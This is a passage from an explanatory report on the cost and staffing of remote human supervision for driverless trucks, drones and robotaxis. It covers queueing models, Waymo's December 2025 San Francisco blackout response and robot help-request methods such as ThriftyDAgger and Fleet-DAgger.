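| Drones on a restricted site, Wing | Up to 50 to 1 | Regulator's limit | $0.60 |
| Drones on a restricted site, Zipline | Up to 10 to 1 | Regulator's limit | $3.00, plus observers |

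### Why a mine can have a lower ratio than a taxi fleet

Rio Tinto has fewer machines per supervisor than Waymo, which runs about 43 taxis per supervisor on public streets. This seems to contradict the idea that predictable surroundings allow a higher ratio. The ratios differ partly because mine controllers watch and coordinate their trucks, while Waymo's assistants mostly answer requests.

Rio Tinto also has little reason to raise the ratio. Suppose a truck moves 1,000 tonnes an hour and each tonne brings a profit of $1. Going from 25 to 50 trucks per supervisor would save 60 cents per truck-hour. The truck earns that in about two seconds, so the company would lose money if having fewer supervisors made each truck wait three more seconds an hour.

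The main benefit of a controlled site may be that simpler machines can work there safely. Rio Tinto began introducing driverless equipment in the late 2000s, long before driverless taxis carried passengers through cities. Comparing today's supervision ratios doesn't show this advantage, because only the most capable machines work on open streets.

### What the formula leaves out

Supervisors' wages are only one of the costs of keeping a machine going. A fuller version of the formula is:

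support cost per machine-hour = supervision + recovery + maintenance + delay + accidents

Some recovery jobs are very simple. Jacobs reports in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that a Waymo car cannot continue if a passenger leaves a door slightly open. Tow operators receive about $22 to $24 to close the door, and $60 to $80 to tow a car. One operator said finding the car can take 10 minutes to an hour, and the payment doesn't always cover fuel and labour. If so, contractors bear some of the cost, and the price may rise.

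In the example below, the two prices come from the middle of those ranges. The other numbers are invented.

| Cost | Assumption | Cost per car-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | 40 to 1 at $30 an hour | $0.75 |
| Closing doors | One $23 call every 100 hours | $0.23 |
| Towing | One $70 call every 200 hours | $0.35 |
| Delay | 1 minute an hour, with the car's time worth $25 an hour | $0.42 |
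| Accidents | $500,000 every million hours | $0.50 |

The four costs that the simple formula omits add up to $1.50, twice the cost of supervision. They don't include cleaning, charging or routine maintenance. If the company doubled its ratio to 80 to 1, it would save about 38 cents. But if the cars then waited two minutes an hour instead of one, the extra delay would cost 42 cents, more than the company saved.

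Maintenance can also cost more than supervision. FreightWaves' *How it's delivered* describes ground staff at a Wing site in Texas who make simple fixes when a drone reports a fault and set aside harder cases for a repair centre. If one worker paid $30 an hour looked after 10 drones, maintenance would cost $3 per drone-hour. A pilot supervising 20 drones at the same wage would cost half as much.

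Recovering a stopped vehicle can be dangerous as well as expensive. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes an incident at a mine in Western Australia where a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Two driverless trucks lost their connection and stopped, as the procedure required. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually, and both trucks unexpectedly drove forward while the operators were trying to board. Nobody was hurt. The safe stop worked, but recovering the trucks put people next to them, and a supervision ratio would not reflect that risk.

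### What it costs to make a site predictable

A company can spend money on preparing its site instead of on supervisors. It may put up fences and gates, map the site, widen the roads, standardise its boxes or extend its wireless network. Some of these costs recur. A mine has to update its map as digging changes the layout, and a drone operator may have to pay someone to keep people away from the launch area.

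The loss of flexibility is harder to price. At Greater Nammuldi, a contractor cannot drive an ordinary pickup truck into the driverless zone. A warehouse built around one size of container may have to turn away a customer whose goods don't fit, and a drone company with a permit for one site can't follow demand to another.

Considering supervision alone, the annual saving from a more predictable site is:

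saving = machine-hours × hourly cost of a supervisor × (1/old ratio − 1/new ratio)

Suppose fences, mapping and lost flexibility cost a company $500,000 a year. Each of its robots works 5,000 hours a year. The company can share supervisors between sites, so it pays only for the supervision time it needs.

| Robots | Old ratio | New ratio | Saving per year | Worth $500,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
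| 40 | 5 to 1 | 25 to 1 | $960,000 | Yes |
| 10 | 5 to 1 | 25 to 1 | $240,000 | No |
| 40 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | $120,000 | No |

The company needs at least 21 robots for the first improvement to pay for itself. A fence costs the same however many robots are behind it, so a controlled site suits operations where many machines work close together for many hours. It also suits machines that would otherwise need a lot of supervision. Once each supervisor can oversee many robots, another fence rarely saves enough on supervision to pay for itself.

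Rio Tinto's spending on automation makes sense only if it brings benefits beyond savings on drivers' wages. The company doesn't disclose the total, but observers quoted by the BBC put it at several billion dollars, including automated trains and drills. If all 360 trucks worked every hour of the year, replacing a $30-an-hour driver in each with one controller per 25 trucks, at the same wage, would save about $91 million a year. At that rate, a $2 billion investment would take about 22 years to repay.

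But a driver in the Pilbara costs the company far more than a wage. Fully Loaded's *Automated mining trucks come online for Rio* lists flights, accommodation and facilities for a larger workforce among the savings. The managing director of the mines also estimated that automation raised productivity by about 15 per cent, because machines don't stop for breaks or shift changes. For a truck that moves 1,000 tonnes an hour at a profit of $1 a tonne, a 15 per cent gain is worth $150 an hour, five times the wage in the example. He gave safety as the main reason for automating, and driverless trucks expose fewer people to heavy machinery.

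On a public street, a company can't put up gates or require every pedestrian to carry a GPS unit. It can choose easier streets and avoid bad weather, but then it loses passengers. A city could reserve a lane for driverless vehicles, but that would shift much of the burden to other road users. Paying supervisors is therefore often the only practical choice in the open, even where a controlled street would need fewer.

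### Two models of remote staffing for cars

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, estimated how many remote workers the United States would need if one in ten vehicles were driverless. They assumed that automated driving would fail once every 11,000 miles, the lowest rate any company reported from tests in California in 2018, and that a remote worker would take 10 minutes to deal with each failure. They used national travel data to estimate how many requests for help would arrive at the busiest time of day, and a queueing formula to calculate the staff required.

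The New York area would need 103 remote workers at peak times and Phoenix 43. New York has three times as much traffic but needs only 2.4 times as many people, because random peaks matter less in a large pool. (Requests that arrive in bursts require more spare staff, which the next section covers.)

The study's best-known result is that one remote worker could replace 14,840 human drivers, but only about 760 of those drivers' cars would be moving at any moment. The average American in the study drives 13,476 miles a year, which takes about 450 hours at 30 mph, so the car is parked about 95 per cent of the time. With one worker for every 760 moving cars, supervision would cost about 4 cents per hour of driving.

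Even a ratio of 760 to 1 depends on vehicles needing only ten minutes of help every 11,000 miles, or about 0.05 seconds per mile. Waymo's assistants in 2026 provided up to 10.6 seconds per mile. If they were busy only 10 per cent of the time, that would still be nearly 20 times what Hampshire and colleagues assumed. Reports of failures during tests probably leave out much of what assistants do, such as confirming a lane closure or waking a passenger. Hampshire and colleagues describe their numbers as a lower bound, since several people might work on the same request.

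Using another model, Goodall also found that automated vehicles managed by remote drivers could replace a high proportion of professional drivers in the United States, according to *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*.

Yang (2023), in *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services*, studied a much more labour-intensive service, in which a remote driver steers each taxi to the passenger and then for the whole trip. Each driver controls only one car at a time, but the company can still employ fewer drivers than it has cars. A remote driver who finishes a trip in one part of the city can immediately take over a car in another, while an ordinary driver has to wait with the car.

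The saving depends on how many cars are idle. Yang uses this approximation for the time a taxi takes to reach a passenger:

pick-up time = average trip time / √(idle cars + 1)

If trips take 10 minutes, the pick-up takes 1 minute when 99 cars are idle, 5 minutes when 3 are idle and 10 minutes when none are. Drivers therefore spend nearly all their time carrying passengers when plenty of cars are idle, but up to half their time driving empty cars across the city when hardly any are. When cars are scarce, a company may serve more passengers with fewer drivers, because some cars then always remain idle and the nearest one is closer to the passenger.

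Yang tested this with New York taxi records from June 2015. With 8,000 cars, the company could employ 42 per cent fewer drivers than cars and fulfil roughly the same share of requests. With only 4,000 cars, choosing the best number of drivers raised the share of requests fulfilled by 20.7 per cent compared with having one driver per car. As Yang acknowledges, an ordinary taxi company could achieve some of the gain seen with 4,000 cars by refusing distant passengers, but it might then have to pay drivers to sit in idle cars.

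With 42 per cent fewer drivers than cars, there are about 1.7 cars per driver, which costs $17.40 per car-hour at the illustrative wage. Remote assistance, with 40 cars per person, costs 75 cents per car-hour. Sharing remote drivers removes the time they would spend waiting, but someone still has to drive every mile. Yang warns that remotely driven cars may cost more and travel more slowly. In Yang's simulations, profits rose substantially even when the cars and drivers were much more expensive, though no taxi company has yet confirmed this at the scale of New York.

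### Where the work goes

Remote supervisors do only a small part of the work that drivers did. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports on research suggesting that driverless taxi services redistribute work across other roles. Salvador puts the world's commercial robotaxi fleet at about 8,000 vehicles at the end of 2025. At Waymo's ratio, that fleet would need fewer than 200 remote assistants on duty, or about 900 employees to cover shifts and absences.

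A George Washington University study cited by The Daily Upside estimated that switching to driverless taxis could reduce frontline jobs by 57 to 76 per cent. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) mentions modelling with the same upper figure and describes it as a cut in frontline driving jobs, so the remaining workers may simply be drivers. If the remaining jobs are instead new ones that support the cars, 24 to 43 people would do the work of every 100 drivers. At $30 an hour, and assuming one car for each driver replaced, their labour would cost about $7 to $13 per car-hour, ten to seventeen times the cost of supervision at 40 to 1. In that case, cheaper cleaning or repairs could easily save more than a better ratio.

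Some drivers are moving into the new jobs. In Nashville, drivers have started to clean, maintain and reposition the Waymo cars that people can book through the Lyft app. Those who keep driving may earn less. The Irish Times cites a study which found that taxi drivers' average daily income in Wuhan, China, fell by 11 per cent after driverless taxis arrived, even though the drivers worked longer hours.

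Rio Tinto told the BBC that nobody had lost a job because of automation. Some truck drivers became controllers, while others learned to operate excavators or moved to mines that still use ordinary trucks. A union coordinator expects these options to run out eventually. Keeping 25 ordinary trucks running day and night takes about 120 drivers, including cover for absences, while one controller's post takes about five people. At that ratio, more than 110 of the 120 drivers have to find other work.

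## What happens when many machines need help at once?

A few dozen people can support thousands of machines as long as the machines ask for help at different times. If one event makes a thousand of them ask for help at once, the same people may need half an hour to reach them all. This happened to Waymo's taxis during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and the stopped cars held up an ambulance and two fire crews.

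### Staffing a shared pool

Suppose a company has 3,000 vehicles, each of which requests help once an hour, and each request takes one minute to answer. That makes 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 50 people busy on average.

Fifty people would not be enough, because the requests arrive at random. At one moment 43 vehicles may need help, and at another 58. As with the pavement robots, quiet moments don't make up for busy ones. A common rule for staffing call centres and similar services is to add the square root of the average:

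people on duty = average number busy + √(average number busy)

The square root of 50 is about 7, so the company needs 57 people. The rule uses a square root because variations in the timing of independent requests partly cancel out, as when one vehicle needs help sooner than usual and another needs it later. With an average of 50 requests in progress, the number at any moment typically differs from the average by about 7. If the average is four times as large, the typical difference only doubles.

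| Vehicles | People busy on average | Extra people | People on duty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 30 to 1 |
| 300 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 43 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 7 | 57 | 53 to 1 |
| 12,000 | 200 | 14 | 214 | 56 to 1 |

The ratio of vehicles to supervisors rises with the size of the fleet, even though the vehicles are identical. It cannot exceed 60 to 1, because each vehicle needs one minute of a supervisor's time in every 60. Fifty separate companies with 60 vehicles each would need 100 supervisors in total, while a single pool could handle all 3,000 vehicles with 57.

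The larger pool also answers faster. According to the standard queueing formula for random requests of varying length, about a quarter of requests in the 3,000-vehicle fleet wait, for 9 seconds on average. In the 60-vehicle fleet, a third wait, for a minute on average.

The 57 people would be busy 88 per cent of the time, well above the 70 per cent at which operators' performance starts to suffer. Keeping to 70 per cent would take 72 people, or one for about every 42 vehicles. On average 22 of them would be free, about three times the typical random variation in the number who are busy, so vehicles would hardly ever wait.

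### When the requests share a cause

The square-root rule works only if one vehicle's request does not make another's more likely. A blackout, a flood or a software fault can give every vehicle in an area the same problem at the same time, which leads to correlated requests. The time needed to deal with them is:

clearing time = vehicles × time per case / people on duty

If 1,000 cars request help at once and each case takes two minutes, 70 people need about 29 minutes to clear the queue. The average car waits about 14 minutes. To start on every case within two minutes, the company would need 500 people.

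If the whole fleet requests help at once, the time to clear the queue is the number of vehicles per supervisor multiplied by the time per case. With two-minute cases, the 60-vehicle fleet in the table would take an hour and the 3,000-vehicle fleet an hour and three quarters. The larger pool of supervisors is more efficient on ordinary days, but it would take longer to clear a fleet-wide queue because it has fewer people per vehicle.

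Even the 29-minute estimate is optimistic, because it holds only if the assistants have nothing else to do. If the fleet had another 2,000 cars elsewhere that kept making ordinary requests, about 33 of the 70 assistants would be busy with those, and the queue would take about 55 minutes to clear.

The calculation also assumes that each car needs help only once, but a car that gets past one dark traffic signal soon reaches the next. Suppose 800 cars each drive for five minutes between requests and need one minute of help each time. One person can support six cars, so 70 people can support only 420. With 800 on the road, the queue never clears, and each car waits about 5.4 minutes at every stop, longer than it drives between stops. The company would have to add about 63 more people or take 380 cars off the road.

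Stopped cars can also create more work by blocking other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some Waymo robotaxis blocked others during the blackout. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout began with a fire at an electrical substation. It cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases, however, a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for an answer.

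This worked for several hours. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But as the blackout continued into the evening, the cars sent confirmation requests faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply.

Most of the details come from two filings to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) filed one, and SFMTA filed the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency management departments. The times of the mayor's messages come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

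| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
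| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

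The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff first called Waymo's first-responder hotline about it at 5:28, and at 5:55 were still asking when a field team would arrive. The dispatcher who called about the car on Grant Avenue was on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers who called the hotline also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. At the same time, they were handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day, the great majority of them unrelated to driverless cars. The hotline had failed before, in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

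SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The real number was probably higher, because city staff put their normal duties ahead of filling in reports.

### Was it 1,600 cars or 1,600 stops?

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the area affected by the blackout and made 1,593 stops, according to the company's filing. The cars averaged 1.9 stops each, though some may not have stopped at all and others may have stopped many times. A Waymo spokesperson also told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area. SFCTA, the county transport authority, mistakes stops for cars when it refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, as does KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026),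 which gives a similar number.

The regulator counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total of 1,593 includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers, so dark signals probably caused fewer. But the total leaves out shorter waits, and it counts a two-minute stop the same as one that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo has not told the city how long the stops lasted or where they happened. At first it would not give the total, which it called a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

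More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The rest ended when somebody came to move the car, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks moved 62 cars and first responders moved two, while the city recorded at least four moved by first responders.

### Why the backlog grew

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first began operating and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The checks would have created little work with 50 cars in the affected area, but with hundreds they overwhelmed the people who handled them.

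Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo's own timeline partly supports him, since nearly an hour passed after requests surged before Waymo suspended service. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had let riders finish their trips instead of cancelling them at once. It also found that evening that the power company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

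Another explanation, reported in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, is that mobile service failed and cut the cars off from the assistants. In its filing, Waymo does not mention this and attributes the delays to the number of requests. More assistants would shorten a queue but would not help a car they could not reach. Most of the stops ended with the cars driving on, which fits a backlog better than a complete loss of contact, though some cars may have had both problems.

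### Fewer requests, or one answer for all of them

A company can prevent some surges by letting its cars make more decisions without human help. If a car can safely cross an intersection where the traffic lights are out without asking for confirmation, it doesn't add a request to the queue. Waymo has updated its software so that its cars cross such intersections more decisively.

However, Waymo's experience with floods shows the danger of relying too much on the software's judgement. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026 and ended up in a creek. Waymo then recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because the software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. This was the opposite of the error in the blackout, when cars stopped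 although they could probably have gone on. Because all the cars run much the same software, many of them can make the same wrong decision at once.

A second way to reduce requests is to answer them all together. Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives every car there that context. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a Waymo manager said that cars in such an area would not need to contact an assistant about dark signals. Waymo also gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

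Sending one instruction to every car in a blackout area resembles the group orders that let one person command a swarm. If an assistant takes ten minutes to confirm the blackout and mark the area, that could replace 2,000 minutes of answering 1,000 cars individually. This approach should suit blackouts particularly well because the answer is nearly the same at every dark signal. In December, Waymo would have had about five hours to send the instruction between the first dark signals and the surge in requests for help.

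Giving every car the same instruction suits some emergencies less well than others. In a flood, one street may be passable while the next is under half a metre of water, so cars on the two streets need different instructions. An earthquake might block some roads with rubble and leave others clear. The company can tell all its cars to avoid the area, but those already inside still need individual help to get out.

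### Deciding who gets help first

When requests outnumber the people available, the order in which they are answered affects how long an urgent request waits. In the example with 1,000 cars, a car that blocks an ambulance waits about 14 minutes on average if assistants take requests in random order, but only seconds if they take it first. Putting it first makes the other cars wait at most a few seconds longer on average, and the whole queue still takes 29 minutes to clear.

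The order in which supervisors help cars can also affect how long the jam lasts. If four cars are stuck behind a fifth, helping the four first achieves nothing. Smith argues that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Handling the shortest cases first worked well in Mau and Dolan's simulations, but it could be a mistake here because the car in front may take the longest to help.

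Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system to prioritise problems. Triage depends on knowing which cars are in the way, and the city often knows this before Waymo does, so the two need a working hotline. Waymo has trained more hotline staff and, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, promised to keep a line open during large events. From July 2026, a California law (covered in a later section) requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

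### Keeping people in reserve

Bilal Mahmood, the city legislator who called the hearing, concluded that Waymo needed a much larger workforce to call on in emergencies. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the fan-out formula that includes wait time and directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

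Keeping 500 people on duty at all times instead of 70 would ensure that 1,000 simultaneous requests never waited more than two minutes, but it would add $12,900 an hour at $30 per person. That is $4.30 per vehicle-hour across 3,000 vehicles, about six times the cost of the original 70 people. Nearly all of the extra staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Calling in staff from other jobs or from home costs less but takes time. Someone who needs half an hour to start work would be ready just after 70 people had cleared the queue of 1,000 cars. In a blackout that keeps producing new requests for hours, the same person could be very useful. Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added.

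Mahmood also questioned whether assistants in the Philippines should have to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo replied that the assistants' location had made no difference in December. Distance may help, since a blackout in California does not stop people in another country from working. But if cities share a worldwide pool, a surge of requests from one city can leave too few assistants for cars in the others. A company could prevent this by reserving some assistants for the rest of the fleet, though cars in the city with the emergency would then wait longer.

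Recovery crews have to be nearby, so a company cannot pool them across the world. If each of the 64 retrievals had taken a crew 30 minutes, ten crews would have needed more than three hours. Dark traffic signals and jams would have added to that time. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the idea of paying delivery workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars also came up at the hearing. This might work for a car that only needs a door closed, but probably not for one that has to be driven through a jam.

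City officials objected that firefighters and police had become Waymo's roadside assistance by default. When a car blocks emergency crews, dealing with it themselves can be the fastest solution, but it occupies them when the city has the fewest emergency staff to spare.

### Taking the cars off the road

Suspending service does not clear the roads immediately. In December, reports to the city peaked in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service. A suspension therefore works much better if it comes before the surge.

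Five days after the blackout, Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). It did not always act in time after that. In Atlanta in May 2026, streets flooded before the weather service issued its advisory. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a journalist whose 20-minute trip took two and a half hours because her car got stuck three times. The third time, the app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes, but an Uber driver picked her up in about 20. Waymo said that only one car in the city ultimately needed recovery and that a handful of others were temporarily stuck.

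After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures trapped Waymo cars in traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded cars, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) says around a dozen. More remote assistants could hardly have helped, because the cars had nowhere to go. But Waymo knew the date of the fireworks in advance and could have kept more cars away from the area. Later that month, the mayor asked the state to set standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

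If many people come to rely on driverless taxis, pausing the taxis during an emergency also leaves those people without transport just when they may need to get away. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for this dependence.

### Limiting the size of fleets

Cummings and Koopman told Insurance Journal that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. To get one, a company would have to show that it could handle large-scale failures. Koopman argued that after the poor response to a blackout, regulators should also demand some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

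The argument for such a rule is that a larger fleet is more dangerous even if each car works as well as before, because hundreds of stalled cars can block ambulance routes where one would only be a nuisance. The city makes a similar argument in its filing, which asks the state to require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet and service area, and to test the plan in exercises with local agencies.

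The number of cars that one event can affect matters more than the total. A company with 3,000 cars spread over ten cities is less exposed to a blackout than one with all 3,000 in San Francisco. The clearing-time formula gives a rough limit for one area:

largest number of cars = people on duty × longest acceptable clearing time / time per case

With 70 people, two-minute cases and a ten-minute limit, a company could have 350 cars in the area. If its software or a single instruction dealt with nine out of ten requests, it could have 3,500. A fixed limit on the number of cars would therefore be too strict for some companies and too loose for others, and would give them no reason to improve. Requiring each company to demonstrate what it can handle, as Cummings and Koopman suggest, avoids this problem. However, a convincing test would be hard to design, because a company that has practised for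 a blackout may still be unprepared for a flood.

Limits could also change with conditions. In *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again*, Landymore quotes Jeffrey Tumlin, former head of San Francisco's transport agency, who suggested asking how many driverless cars are reasonable for a given time, place and type of weather. Such a limit would let a company run its full fleet on an ordinary afternoon but require a smaller one on a night with fireworks.

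### The floods of November 2026

Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, eleven months after the blackout. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours, reduced the number of its cars on the road and stayed in contact with local emergency services, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

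Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars had blocked intersections before the pause. The mayor said at least five got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger sat in a stopped car for half an hour before remote staff got it into the right-hand lane.

Five stuck cars is far fewer than the 64 retrievals in December, but the two events are hard to compare. The flooding affected particular streets, while the blackout darkened signals across nearly a third of the city and lasted into the night. Waymo also had fewer cars on the road during the flooding, which alone would have reduced requests for help. The smaller fleet and closer contact with the city were still improvements. The half-hour wait suggests that some cases were still slow to resolve, though it does not show whether the passenger was waiting for an assistant or the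 assistant was struggling to find a way out. The storm was also a poor test of the new blackout instruction, which tells cars how to cross dark intersections and would not help them judge the depth of water.

Waymo acted earlier when more storms approached the following week. It announced on Sunday 22 November that it would pause its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. the next day, before the worst of the weather was due. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company had been discussing the forecast with the city for several days. Waymo gave no date for resuming and said it would restore service gradually as the weather improved. Forecasts made the early pause possible, but a substation fire or an earthquake would come without warning.

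## How does a robot decide when to ask for help?

A company can also reduce requests by changing when its robots ask for help. Most robots ask when a measure of uncertainty or danger passes a set level, called the request threshold. If the threshold is low, robots ask early and often, as some of Waymo's cars did at dark traffic signals, so each supervisor can support fewer of them. Raising it lets robots attempt more on their own, but they also make more unchecked mistakes.

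### The price of false alarms

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions, and 10 of them need a person. Its detector, the software that determines when to ask for help, catches 90 per cent of those 10 but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other decisions. The robot sends 9 necessary requests and about 100 unnecessary ones. With a more sensitive detector that catches 99 per cent but raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the rest, the robot sends about 509 requests in total.

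The last column of the table assumes that the 10,000 decisions take 50 hours, each request takes a minute to answer and the supervisor is busy 70 per cent of the time.

| Detector | Failures caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Requests | Robots per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 10 | 210 |
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 109 | 19 |
| Catches 99%, 5% false alarms | 9.9 | 500 | 509 | 4 |

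Catching about one more failure takes 400 more requests, which cost $200 in supervisor time at $30 an hour. That is a small amount to spend to prevent a collision, but a large amount to prevent a dropped parcel.

Making the robot more reliable barely helps if the detector stays the same. If only one decision in 10,000 needed a person, the detector with 1 per cent false alarms would still send about 101 requests per 10,000 decisions, nearly all of them about decisions the robot would have got right. The next section covers the failures the detector misses, which never reach a supervisor.

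The simplest detectors are fixed rules. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with two such rules. One sent an alert when a robot had moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, and the other when it had explored no new ground for 10 seconds. These rules are easy to understand, but they react only once the robot is already in difficulty, and they don't account for whether a person could help.

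### Asking when a situation is new or risky

For robots that learn by imitating people, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains several versions of the robot's controller, each on a different random sample of human demonstrations, and compares the movements they produce. If the movements differ too much, the situation is probably unlike anything in the demonstrations, and the robot asks for help.

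Even a familiar task, such as fitting a ring over a peg, can be difficult, so the software also estimates how likely the robot is to finish it. The robot asks for help if that likelihood is too low.

The supervisor only has to choose a budget for help requests, such as 1 per cent of time steps. The software then sets each threshold at the level that 1 per cent of the robot's past situations exceeded. Either test can trigger a request, so the total can exceed the budget. In the main experiment, unfamiliar situations triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and risky ones at 0.79 per cent.

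Once a person has taken over, the robot regains control only when its proposed movements closely match the person's and its estimated risk is below the median. This test is stricter than the one for asking for help, which keeps control from passing back and forth. The software adds the person's corrections to its training examples and retrains after each attempt.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a person had watched constantly during training and decided when to step in. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, it succeeded in only 49. When it could still ask for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, but the person performed about a fifth of the movements. A real surgical robot that threaded a cable around four pegs succeeded alone in 12 of 15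 attempts. With help, it succeeded in all 15, and the person performed only about 2 per cent of the movements.

In the part of the study most relevant to supervision ratios, ten people each supervised three simulated arms. They played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them, except in the condition where they had to monitor the robots. With SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, a robot asks for help when it predicts that its movement would differ too much from a person's.

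| Who decided when to help | Interventions | Movements by the person | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, by watching | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger let people complete more work with fewer interruptions. But each session lasted 350 time steps, so three robots took up about half of a person's time. At that rate, a supervisor who was busy 70 per cent of the time could support only four robots.

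### Sharing a few people among many robots

A threshold determines whether a robot should ask for help, but when several robots ask at once, someone or something has to choose which ones to help. In *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), software scores every robot at each time step and sends free supervisors to those with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum period, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if supervisors are free.

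In the recommended version, supervisors first help robots that have stopped and need a reset, then those least sure what to do, then those most likely to get stuck. At the very beginning, however, supervisors leave stopped robots idle and teach the others. A poorly trained robot would soon need another reset, while a correction can improve the software that all the robots share.

The researchers judged each method by its return on human effort:

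return on human effort = (people / robots) × tasks completed / (1 + human time)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. A fleet that does less work can score higher on this measure. If one fleet completes 1,000 tasks with 100 units of human time and another of the same size completes 500 with 10 units, the second has more than four times the return. A warehouse manager with orders to ship might well prefer the first.

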